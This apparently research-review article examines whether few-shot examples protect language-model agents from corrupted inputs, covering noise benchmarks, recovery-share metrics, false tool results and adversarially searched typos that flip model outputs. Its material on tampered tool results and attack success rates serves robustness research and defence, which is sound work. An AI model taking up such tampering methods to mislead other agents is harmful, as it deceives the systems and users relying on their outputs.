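# Few-shot examples as a defence against corrupted inputs to language-model decision-makers

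## Corrupted inputs, examples in the prompt, and how to measure a rescue

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model a few worked examples before it handles a new case. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and writes by picking one continuation after another. If the prompt contains three customer complaints, each followed by the department that should deal with it, and then a fourth complaint with no department, the most likely continuation is the name of a department. Developers mostly use the technique to improve results on ordinary inputs, but it might also defend against corrupted ones. If a message is misspelt, cut short or tampered with, a few examples might lead the model back to the output it would have produced from the undamaged message. This defence requires no retraining and little beyond a longer prompt, but how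 well it works is much less settled.

Corrupted inputs matter most for decision-makers, meaning language models whose output is a choice among actions, because a person or a machine then carries out the choice. Suppose a delivery firm uses a model to decide what to do with parcels its drivers could not hand over. The model reads a short status report and replies with one of four actions: leave with a neighbour, retry tomorrow, return to depot, or ask the driver. One report reads "Gate locked, customer wants delivery tomorrow after nine", and the right action is to retry tomorrow. If a bad phone link turns the report into "Gte lokd, custmer wnts dlvry tmrw aftr 9", the right action is still to retry tomorrow, but the model may well pick another.

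The delivery agent makes one choice and stops, but most agents work in a loop. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the agent receives only an observation of the world's state, such as a screenshot, and picks an action, such as a click. The state changes, and the loop repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps. A scoring function then checks whether the final state meets the goal. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) describes language-model planners in the same terms and adds that the model must infer the hidden state from everything it has observed so far. A bad observation can therefore spoil both the choice at its own step and later choices, because it stays in the record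 that the model reads at every later step.

### Kinds of corruption

A corrupted input is one that noise, loss or tampering has changed while the right action stays the same. The damage comes in several kinds, which the delivery agent could meet as follows:

- Random noise, which alters characters or words without regard to their meaning, as the phone link does.
- Missing content: the report breaks off after "Gate locked".
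- Irrelevant content: the report is intact but arrives with a note that van 12 got new tyres on Monday.
- False content: a clerk copies the wrong line, and the customer now appears to want the parcel returned to the depot.
- Edits by an adversary: someone who would like the parcel adds "all deliveries for this street go to the side door of number 9".

An adversary can use any of the other kinds as raw material. The difference lies in how the edit comes about: random typos hit the decisive word only by luck, whereas an adversary searches for the edit that does the damage. An adversary may also want one particular action, and experimenters then need two scores. The task success rate is the share of trials in which the model does what the user asked, and the attack success rate is the share in which it does what the tamperer wanted. The two need not add up to 100%, since an agent can fail the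 user without obeying the attacker. (Sun and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" for something else again, an agent's behaviour on tasks that are themselves harmful.)

Some damaged inputs don't meet the condition that the right action stays the same. If the report breaks off after "Gate locked", the best remaining move is to ask the driver, and no prompt can undo some losses. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring to account for this. If needed information has been removed, the agent can still succeed, but it has to request the missing item first. A tool that times out is a similar borderline case, because the right action is now to retry or switch tools. Several of the benchmarks below include such failures, so their results cover somewhat more than corruption in the strict sense.

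Damage also varies in severity, the amount of the input that has changed. For random deletion, severity is the share of words lost. Other kinds of damage need a constructed scale. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) built one in *ToolRobustBench* by stacking edits. The light condition applies one weak edit, the medium condition applies a stronger edit or adds a second, and the heavy condition applies the strongest edit, often with others on top. Across seven models, average success on single tool calls was 0.979 on clean inputs and 0.869, 0.724 and 0.491 under light, medium and heavy edits. Success does not fall in this order for every kind of damage. For example, an outright tool failure counts as heavier than a mixture of stale and partial data, but it is easier to recognise.

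### What examples could contribute

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay as they were. Fine-tuning is further training that does change the weights. Write x for the undamaged input, x̃ for the corrupted one, and D for a set of k examples (x₁, a₁), …, (xₖ, aₖ), each an input paired with the right action. The model then picks an action a from

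P(a | x̃, D).

The prompt is zero-shot when k = 0 and few-shot when k is small. Papers also call the examples demonstrations, exemplars or shots. The defence works to the extent that adding D raises the probability of the right action on x̃ towards its level on x.

In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) handle sequential decisions by replacing the single input with a history of every observation, action and reward up to the current step. The examples become complete runs of a task under the best policy, written as text. At each step, the model computes a distribution over actions given the history and those runs. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues allow only action words as output and take the most probable one.

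That last restriction affects what examples can do. Suppose the delivery firm's software accepts only the word RETRY and the model writes "I would suggest trying again tomorrow". The decision is sound, but the software records a failure. A single example ending in RETRY might fix this, and it would supply only the output format. Examples might also supply the rule that leads from input to action. For instance, the firm might return every parcel to the depot after a second failed attempt, which a model could not guess. Or examples might show how to handle the corruption itself. A garbled report paired with the right action is evidence that "tmrw" means tomorrow and that a mangled text is no reason to send the parcel back.

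Older work on classification gives some reason to take the modest possibilities seriously. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered performance only marginally, and models given only the inputs or only the set of labels could keep up to 95% of the gain if the format was right. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition, in which the examples indicate which familiar task is at hand, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If most of the benefit comes from recognition, examples would help a delivery agent mainly by showing it what kind of job it has, which a garbled report may have obscured.

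Another result also appears to show an example helping a model cope with the corruption itself. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B on grade-school maths questions with random character noise. The model answered about 44% correctly with no help, 68% with an added instruction, and 79% with one example. These scores don't show whether the example taught the model to interpret the noisy text or just to set out its answer properly.

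One way to distinguish the possibilities is to vary the examples. A clean example has an undamaged input, while a matched example has the same kind of damage as the test input. Either can convey the format and the rule, but only a matched example shows how to handle the damage, so any advantage of matched over clean examples is evidence of treatment. An example with a faulty answer, action or format may also do harm of its own. The other way is to measure how the examples affect performance on clean inputs.

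### How much current agents lose

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, took existing benchmarks for tool-using assistants and for question answering by search, and added noise to either the user's messages or the results that tools return. Average accuracy across 24 models fell by 20.8% in relative terms. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 0.41 to 0.31 under tool noise on one benchmark, a loss of ten points, or about a quarter of its score. Wang and colleagues drew the noise categories from real interaction logs, but they tuned the noise generator to hurt a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so the average drop is closer to a stress-test result than to a forecast for ordinary use.

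The effect of noise depends heavily on where it enters. On another of the benchmarks, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.56 to 0.50 when the noise was in the user's messages and to 0.30 when it was in the tool results. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can use general knowledge to repair a muddled request, but not to replace a lost fact about the current state of the task. The results of Zheng and colleagues fit that account. Average success was 0.918 when they altered the names and descriptions of tools, and 0.455 when they altered what the tools returned. This is a problem for the delivery agent, whose only evidence about the parcel is the status report.

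*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks, giving each tool call only a 60% chance of a proper response. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points, although some of the smaller drops are within measurement noise.

Corrupted inputs also lower the scores of newer and stronger models. Xu and colleagues tested ten of them, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of professional office work and one of long workflows across software applications. They altered one of four sources at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed something, added something irrelevant or made something false. Scores fell by an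 average of 21.8% on the first benchmark and 26.4% on the second, again in relative terms. The losses varied widely between models. On the office work, GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%.

Xu and colleagues then read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the altered one. In 27 of them, the model's written reasoning never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In none did the model suggest that its instructions, context or tool output might have changed. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. The audit covered only failures, from a single model they chose because its performance had fallen furthest, so it cannot show how often models notice damage and recover. It does suggest that a decision-maker that fails on corrupted input often treats that input as ordinary.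 If so, a matched example could help by showing that inputs of this sort can be damaged.

Errors that are hard to notice seem to do more harm than obvious ones. In tests of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by about five. The groups are small, with around twenty edits each, but the researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that a false description triggers no error message.

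*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that corrupted inputs can mislead a model. It gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems along with calculators and algebra tools, and a hidden program replaced at most one tool result per trial with a plausible wrong one. Haiku 4.5 fell from 100% correct to 72.4% (21 of 29 corrupted trials), and Sonnet 5 fell from 100% to 81.5% (22 of 27). The samples are small, and the 95% interval for Haiku runs from 55% to 86%. The problems are easy enough to solve without the tools, so the models could have caught the errors but often did not.

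Sun and colleagues tested more mundane disturbances on the desktop. They applied nine, including pop-up windows, a changed screen resolution, a lost network connection and a stray mouse click, to 369 tasks from OSWorld, an established test of computer use. The strongest existing agent they tried, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of the clean tasks and an average of 18.1% under the nine disturbances. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from pop-ups, the changed resolution and demands to log in. Pop-ups cut its success rate to 10.3%, while stray marks drawn on the screen cut it only to 23.3%. General-purpose models completed so few of the clean tasks (5.4% for GPT-4o) that their small absolute drops are little evidence of robustness.

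### Recovery share and the four cells

Suppose now that a defence wins some of this back. The natural measure is the recovery share, the part of the lost performance that the defence restores:

recovery share = (defended − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Here "defended" is the score on corrupted inputs with the defence in place, and the other two scores are measured without it. Suppose the delivery agent picks the right action for 80% of clean reports and 50% of garbled ones, and adding three examples to the prompt raises the score on garbled reports to 65%. Corruption lowered the score by 30 points and the examples restored 15 of them, so the recovery share is one half.

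Researchers who study the inner workings of models use the same ratio to measure how far an intervention on a corrupted run restores the original result. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) points out that the ratio is unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close, because the denominator is then tiny and a trivial change produces a very large percentage. The ratio can also exceed one or fall below zero.

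A more serious trouble is that the ratio ignores what the examples do to clean inputs. Suppose the same three examples lift the agent's clean score from 80 to 90, perhaps because it now always answers in the form the software accepts. Ten points of improvement were then available with no corruption in sight. Of the 15 points gained on garbled reports, only 5 are specific to corruption:

(65 − 50) − (90 − 80) = 5.

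The gap between clean and garbled reports shrank from 30 points to 25. The recovery share of one half is calculated correctly, and the firm has good reason to be pleased with the 15-point gain, but reading that share as half of the damage repaired would be badly misleading.

A sound test therefore needs both clean and corrupted inputs, each with and without the examples. Subtracting the gain on clean inputs from the gain on corrupted ones assumes that a general improvement adds the same number of points to both, which fails when clean scores are already near 100% and have little room to rise. Corrupted inputs might also make a model break the required format more often. An example that teaches only the format would then produce a gain that looks specific to corruption. Comparing clean examples with matched ones helps with this format problem.

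Comparing four cells also requires many trials, because the sampling errors of all four add up. With 100 independent trials per cell, the standard error on the 5-point effect in the delivery case is about 8.5 points, so the effect would be indistinguishable from noise. For 5 points to equal two standard errors, each cell needs nearly 1,200 trials. Running the same tasks in every cell usually reduces the number of trials needed, but experiments with a few dozen tasks can detect only large effects.

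Some published results fill all four cells, mostly for defences other than examples, and show how far the two measures can diverge. Sun and colleagues, for example, defended desktop agents by combining extra training in disturbed environments with a second model that monitors the screen and summarises what has changed. Chen and colleagues added recovery notes to the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on which tool can replace which, when to retry, and how often recovery had succeeded before. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi made the model re-check its work before submitting an answer. Fang and Ke did use examples, on a paint-mixing task in which the container may be dirty or the tubes may be mislabelled.

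| Defence | Clean, without → with | Corrupted, without → with | Recovery share | Points specific to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented delivery case, three examples | 80 → 90 | 50 → 65 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Extra training and a watching model, desktop tasks | 24.2 → 27.8 | 18.1 → 22.3 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| Recovery notes, failing tools | 64.3 → 65.3 | 20.1 → 36.9 | 0.38 | 15.8 |
| Forced re-check, Haiku 4.5, false tool results | 100 → 100 | 72.4 → 100 | 1.00 | 27.6 |
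| Examples, paint mixing, dirty container | 52 → 58 | 46 → 56 | 1.67 | 4 |
| Examples, paint mixing, wrong labels | 52 → 58 | 6 → 2 | −0.09 | −10 |

The desktop defence looks much better than the recovery notes when measured by recovery share, at 0.69 against 0.38. The order reverses when they are measured by points specific to corruption, because the desktop agent improved almost as much on clean tasks as on disturbed ones on average. Pop-ups and login demands were exceptions, with success rising by 11.2 and 9.7 points respectively, compared with 3.6 points on clean tasks.

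The recovery notes barely changed performance on clean inputs, as a remedy for corruption should. However, Chen and colleagues updated the notes after each task using the benchmark's score of whether the agent had succeeded, and an agent in real use seldom gets such feedback.

The forced re-check has the best figures in the table, but it was tested in an easy setting. Only one tool result per trial was false, so a model that repeated the call got the true value. This happened in 11 of the 55 corrupted trials with the re-check, pooled over both Claude models. Clean accuracy was already 100%, so the clean trials could not have shown a general improvement.

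The paint-mixing rows bear most directly on examples. Fang and Ke put two successful runs into the prompt of a plain planner, both from disturbed versions of the task. In one, the agent tests the tube marked red, finds that it holds blue, and looks for the real red. The examples were therefore matched to the disturbance, at least for wrong labels, but the planner still failed to detect wrong labels, and its success rate fell from 6% to 2%. The examples did better with a dirty container. The recovery share there is 1.67, but this is inflated by a small denominator, because the dirt had lowered success by only six points and the examples raised it by ten. Fang and Ke conclude that examples bring marginal gains and do not induce the habit of checking. The success rates in their tables are all even numbers, which suggests 50 trials per cell. If that is right, neither change is much more than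 one standard error from zero.

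## Questions with typos, reworded phrases or irrelevant sentences

Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, compared clean examples with matched ones on multi-step reasoning questions, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The models they tested are long out of date, but few later experiments compare the two kinds of example so directly.

### Swapping clean examples for matched ones

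Zheng and Saparov tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and two LLaMA 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems in words. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. One simple maths problem begins "Elsa has 5 cars. Anna has 2 more cars than Elsa" and asks how many they have together. The researchers altered questions like this in four ways:

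- Typo: two neighbouring letters swap places in about one word in ten, but never in a number. Anna now has "2 more cras than Elsa".
- Synonym: each noun or verb has a one-in-five chance of giving way to a dictionary synonym. Anna has "2 more vehicles", and the question asks about automobiles.
- Repetition: "Elsa has 5 cars" appears again just before the question.
- Shortcut: the first step of the solution, "Anna has 7 cars", appears in the problem itself.

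The answer is 12 in every version. The shortcut adds true and useful information, so it hardly counts as corruption. The synonyms fit less well than this example suggests, because the program picked them without regard to context. In another problem, it changed "every day" to "every sidereal day".

The study compared three ways of prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example includes its reasoning. The zero-shot version has no examples and adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In least-to-most prompting, which the researchers used only for the maths problems, each example breaks its problem into smaller questions and answers them in turn.

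With one clean example or none, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 9.7 to 12.2 percentage points on maths problems with synonyms, 4.6 to 6.2 on those with repetition, and 3.4 to 4.4 on those with typos. Zheng and Saparov then gave the models eight examples, of which 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 were matched to the test question. Accuracy mostly rose with the number of matched examples. On maths, going from none to eight matched examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 3.5 points on average, excluding typos, with individual gains of 1.1 to 11.4 points. LLaMA 2 13B did not improve on shortcuts, and matched examples did not improve accuracy on typos.

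The gains are smaller when measured against zero-shot chain-of-thought, which uses no examples. The largest was 4.8 points, on questions with synonym substitutions when all eight examples had them too. Matching examples to the expected corruption is worthwhile for a developer who already uses clean ones, but a developer who uses none has less to gain from adding matched examples.

Zheng and Saparov did not test matched examples on clean questions, so their results don't show whether matching lowers accuracy there. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) includes that comparison for one kind of disturbance. It added irrelevant sentences to 100 maths problems, after which models solved fewer than 30% of the problems consistently. Examples that contained irrelevant sentences worked better than clean ones under every prompting method, and did not lower accuracy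 on the original GSM8K questions. This is good evidence that the models learned something about the disturbance from the examples.

A plausible reason is that an example can show the model that some of the numbers in a problem don't matter, a rule that also applies to other problems with irrelevant sentences. Misspellings have no such rule, so the model has to work out what each damaged word was, and seeing "cras" paired with a correct solution does little to help it read "thye".

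### Why typos were different

Zheng and Saparov have another explanation. They suspect that models have already learned what the examples could teach them, because typos are so common in pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. This combines two claims, that familiarity with typos makes them less harmful and that it leaves nothing for examples to add.

The first claim has some support. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that imitates human slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and compares it with one that makes the same kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard layout. At a typo rate of 40%, a small Gemma 3 model solved 42.7% of maths problems with human-like typos and 26.0% with typos that ignored the layout. On the four other tasks the difference was under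 five points. At a typo rate of 70%, however, errors from Wikipedia's edit history did more harm on four of the five tasks than typos that ignored the layout, though the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that change a word's meaning.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain how misspellings can harm a language model's reasoning. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Swapping letters in one word in ten cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on maths problems from 95% to 79%. Errors typical of text-scanning software broke up even more words but lowered accuracy only to 91%, apparently because the resulting pieces were familiar to the model.

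That finding supports the first claim but weakens the second. Zheng and Saparov used swapped letters as their typos, and these seem to be among the less familiar kinds. If models still handle them badly, they could still have learned something from the examples.

A simpler explanation is that typos had lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by only about four points, so there was little to recover. The loss was small partly because Zheng and Saparov kept typos out of numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that, in maths problems that models had solved in clean form, swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when they changed a number and in 33% when they did not. A changed number is also hard to detect, because the text still looks sound if 48 becomes 84, and no example can reveal the original number. None of these experiments varies both how common an error is in training data and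 whether the examples are matched, so the pretraining explanation remains a guess.

Adding more examples does not close the gap between clean and misspelt inputs either. Zhao and colleagues used 0, 1, 3 and 5 examples, which were probably clean, since they put typos only in the task items. The scores of the Gemma and Qwen models rose up to three examples, but the gap hardly changed, as one would expect if the examples conveyed the task and the answer format. This also makes format the more likely explanation for the earlier result in which a single example helped Qwen3-30B with noisy maths questions.

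Recent models remain sensitive to typos. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured losses of several points from typos and altered spacing, even in the largest models it tested. The effect depends on the task. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the typo rate rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Brittlebench* also found that paraphrases by a language model did comparatively little harm and sometimes helped. The synonyms in the 2023 experiment therefore probably did harm by producing strange sentences, and ordinary rewording may be much less of a problem.

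### Repairing the question before answering it

Another way to use examples is to have a model repair the question first. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, built such a method, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4o corrupts ordinary questions in a chosen way. This produces pairs, each with a corrupted question and its original.
2. GPT-4o reads some of these pairs and writes an instruction that would turn the corrupted version into the original. For misspelt questions, the instruction was to correct the spelling while preserving the meaning. For questions with irrelevant sentences, it was to remove details that don't affect the calculation.
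3. A model applies the instruction to a new corrupted question and writes out a corrected version.
4. GPT-4o reads some corrected questions with their answers and writes a second instruction, on how to solve them. Mu and colleagues call this guidance.
5. The model under test receives the corrected question with the guidance, and answers.

According to the paper's equations, the last prompt also contains corrected questions and answers as examples, but the paper's token counts suggest that they were left out. On AQUA, a set of 254 multiple-choice maths questions, the last prompt averaged about 106 tokens for misspelt questions, while a plain prompt with just the misspelt question averaged about 138. The last prompt was therefore too short to contain worked examples, which seem to have influenced the answers only through the instructions that GPT-4o drew from them.

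The main test used GPT-3.5-Turbo on six sets of arithmetic questions. With a plain prompt, the model answered 84.3% of clean questions correctly. The table gives its accuracy on corrupted questions, with ordinary chain-of-thought examples for comparison.

| Corruption | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought examples | Correction and guidance | Recovery share of correction and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
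| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 0.69 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 0.76 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 0.31 |
| Sound-alike words | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant additions | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 | 0.59 |

Irrelevant additions did the most harm, and the full method gained 15.1 points on questions that contained them. Ordinary examples did not help with these questions, which fits the 2023 finding that examples need to contain distractions. On the other four kinds of corruption, ordinary examples achieved between about half and five sixths of the full method's gain.

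The comparison lacks clean scores for either defence, and some of these gains are probably general improvements. On MultiArith, one of the six sets, chain-of-thought examples brought accuracy on questions with letter errors to 96.3%, while the plain prompt reached 90.5% on the clean versions. The examples must therefore have helped with the arithmetic or the presentation of the answer, not just the spelling.

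Mu and colleagues also tested the two stages separately on three question sets, each with letter errors and with sound-alike words. Averaged over those six cases, accuracy was 70.5% with the plain prompt, 71.2% with guidance alone, 74.9% with correction alone and 77.0% with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from correction. Asking the model to correct the question and answer it in a single step gave 69.2%, slightly worse than the plain prompt, so separating the two steps seems to matter.

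The benefit shrinks with better models. On AQUA, the five kinds of corruption lowered the average accuracy of GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini by only 0.9 to 5.4 points, and the method added 1.3 to 3.8. With 254 questions, differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. On questions with words out of order or sound-alike words, accuracy with the method was higher than the plain prompt's accuracy on clean questions, another hint that the method improves accuracy in general. The method also used roughly two to three times as many tokens as a plain prompt.

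Zhu and colleagues had much less success with repair. They tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, using maths problems and yes-or-no questions about a passage, each with two kinds of typo. A prompt that warned the model about noise lowered accuracy in all four conditions, by 4 to 15 points. When the model rewrote its own input, it recovered half the accuracy lost on maths problems with keyboard errors, but its accuracy on the passage questions fell from 73% to 13% because it had altered facts that the answers depended on. When a larger model rewrote the input, all the lost accuracy was recovered in one condition and none in the other three.

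The two sets of results may differ because the questions were corrupted in different ways. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4o corrupt the questions, showing it the correct answer and telling it to keep them understandable, so a reader could undo the errors. Zhu and colleagues placed typos at random, including in numbers. Mu and colleagues also tailored each correction instruction to the kind of corruption in the test, which requires knowing in advance what will go wrong. Their results probably show how well correction can work under favourable conditions.

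### Distracting context and reasoning models

Zhu and colleagues found that writing a long chain of thought before answering did not help GPT-5.4 cope with typos. Keyboard errors in one in ten words lowered its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on questions that were left intact but surrounded by distracting material. Their benchmark covers eleven datasets on document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, or with a "hard negative", a text on a similar topic that doesn't help to answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores in these four conditions were 77.8, 70.8, 62.5 and 48.0.

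The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Lee and colleagues average scores with the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight, so that model's fall from 10.2 to 0.8 on one tool-use dataset sharply lowered its overall average. The declines in larger models are still substantial.

Longer reasoning did not help here either. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark in this test. The models also wrote more when the distracting text resembled the question more closely, which suggests that the extra reasoning was about the distracting text.

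The researchers then compared prompt-based remedies with training, using three open models. Their prompt followed a layout for finding and using relevant documents in a long context. In seven of the nine combinations of model and distraction, it changed the average by less than 7%. The other two both involved the small DeepSeek model, where the average fell by 27% in one case and rose from 6.3 to 14.4 in the other. Three automatic methods for improving the prompt or organising the context did little better, in part because they sometimes discarded information the task required.

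Training had mixed results. For Qwen3-4B with hard negatives, the average was 24.6 without a remedy and 25.0 with the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce given answers, lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answers are correct, raised it to 31.5, and an added reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. The larger Qwen3-30B gained much less, rising from 41.6 to 44.4 with both rewards.

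Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of supervised fine-tuning to forgetting, in which new training displaces abilities the model already had. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training with strong distractions made models more accurate on synthetic maths problems, including problems unlike those in training, so exposure to distractions during training is not harmful in itself.

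These comparisons do not test matched examples against clean ones, so they don't show whether the right examples would have done better than the prompt. They are some evidence against the idea that any sensible addition to the prompt will help. *Brittlebench* found that padding the prompt with extra text was particularly harmful in few-shot settings, where performance fell by as much as 27%. A prompt with examples may therefore be more vulnerable to irrelevant material than a short one.

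### When noise seemed to help

Irrelevant text has also appeared to improve performance. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues reported that models answered questions more accurately when random documents accompanied the one containing the answer. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues reproduced the effect and traced it to the experimental settings. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or a special code if the documents contained no answer, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens.

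The table shows how much this mattered for Llama 3. It gives the model's accuracy with the correct document alone and with 14 random documents added, as Mazuryk and colleagues changed one part of the set-up after another.

| Settings | Correct document alone | With 14 random documents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 14.6 | 67.9 | +53 |
| Same, in the model's chat format | 67.5 | 35.2 | −32 |
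| Same, with a 100-token limit | 77.7 | 80.8 | +3 |
| Same, without the five-token request and the code | 87.0 | 85.1 | −2 |

Under the original settings with only the correct document, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores where the answer should have been, and nearly all of these outputs were wrong. Adding random documents somehow made placeholders less common, and accuracy rose. In the chat format, the main problem was that the 15-token limit cut outputs short. These truncated outputs made up 46% of the wrong answers with the correct document alone and 74% with 14 random documents. Once both problems were fixed, random documents did not help. They had not helped three other recent models even under the original settings, although one, Qwen2.5, gained about two points from them under a differently worded prompt.

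The same mistake is easy to make when testing few-shot examples. If the zero-shot prompt yields blank or unfinished answers, adding almost any example will seem to protect against corrupted inputs. The experimenter needs to state the format equally clearly in every condition, leave enough room for an answer, and read a sample of the raw outputs.

### From answers to actions

Nearly all these tasks end in an answer rather than an action, so they cannot measure how one bad choice affects later ones. Most question sets also give no credit for asking the user to repeat an unclear message. Zhu and colleagues note that agents would need separate tests.

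The closest evidence comes from the tool-use part of the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, where a model handles requests from shop and airline customers. One of the hard negatives surrounds a flight booking with remarks about frequent-flyer status and baggage offers. On the shop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8 to 40.0 with an unrelated chat history and to 25.2 with hard negatives. Prompting changed little here too. With hard negatives, it moved Qwen3-4B from 13.0 to 15.3 and Qwen3-30B from 21.9 to 20.3. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model to 23.1, but the larger one scored only 19.8, so even the remedy that worked best on average did not reliably improve the choice of actions. Lee and colleagues also gave reasoning models tools and let them plan in several steps. This raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them under all three kinds of distraction, partly because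 mistaken ideas carried over from one step to the next.

For the delivery agent, examples are most promising as a defence against irrelevant content. An example could pair a report that mentions new tyres for van 12 with the correct action for the parcel, to show that some lines are irrelevant to the decision. The maths results make it likely that such an example would help more than a clean one, but they don't show by how much. For misspelt reports, there is better evidence for a separate correction step than for matched examples, provided the original words can still be recovered.

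However, correcting typos can introduce errors that are harder to notice. If the model turns "aftr 9" into "after five", the agent reads a fluent report and has no reason to doubt it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a garbled word at least shows that something is wrong.

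## Text altered by an adversary, and examples retrieved to match it

Typos chosen by an adversary lower a model's accuracy much more than the same number of random typos. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. Four random typos per question lowered Mistral-7B's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points, while four typos chosen by an automatic search lowered it by 11.9. The typos chosen against Mistral also worked on Vicuna-33B, a larger model not used in the search, lowering its accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for random typos.

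Chosen edits are also harder to defend against, because an adversary can try many and use any that works. Suppose a random edit has a 2% chance of making the model answer wrongly, and an adversary can try 100 edits with independent effects. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A defence that halves the risk per edit to 1% halves the failures from random noise, but the adversary still succeeds about 63% of the time.

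A few clean examples do not prevent adversarial typos from lowering accuracy. Gan and colleagues left three unaltered examples in the prompt for the BBH benchmark, and four adversarially chosen typos still cut Mistral's accuracy from 50.0% to 39.1%. They did not run the same test without examples, so the examples may have helped somewhat.

### Looking up similar examples for each input

A developer can also have the system choose examples for each input by retrieving the most similar cases from a large store of solved ones. If a report mentions a locked gate, for instance, the system would give the delivery agent examples of how the firm handled earlier locked gates. These examples resemble the input in subject, but their text is uncorrupted unless the store contains damaged reports.

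Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, compared retrieving examples with ordinary few-shot prompting, which draws them at random. Of the three retrievers they tried, BM25 matches shared words, while SBERT and Instructor compare numerical representations of meaning. The main model was LLaMA 2 7B, and all six tasks were classification. Three covered the sentiment of reviews, one the type of a question (TREC), and two whether one text follows from another (RTE and MNLI). Picking one label from a short list resembles the delivery agent's single choice among four actions, but these tasks don't test what happens after a bad choice.

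Three programs added typos to the test inputs or replaced words with near equivalents, searching for a version that the model got wrong. In one case, "maglev is commercially used" became "maglev is commercially utilize", and the model's answer changed from false to true. People coped much better with such edits. On 100 RTE cases, students answered between 82% and 87% correctly, depending on which program had made the edits.

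Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate, but they define it as the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

Averaged over the tasks and the three programs, this was 59.0% with random examples and 54.1% to 54.9% with retrieved ones. Even with the best retriever, Instructor, average accuracy under attack rose only from 33.4% to 38.7%, a recovery share of 0.11. Clean accuracy also rose, from 79.9% to 82.6%, so only about 2.6 of the 5.3 points gained were specific to the attacks. The benefit varied by dataset. Instructor helped a good deal on one set of product reviews but not at all on one set of film reviews, and SBERT did slightly worse than random examples on RTE.

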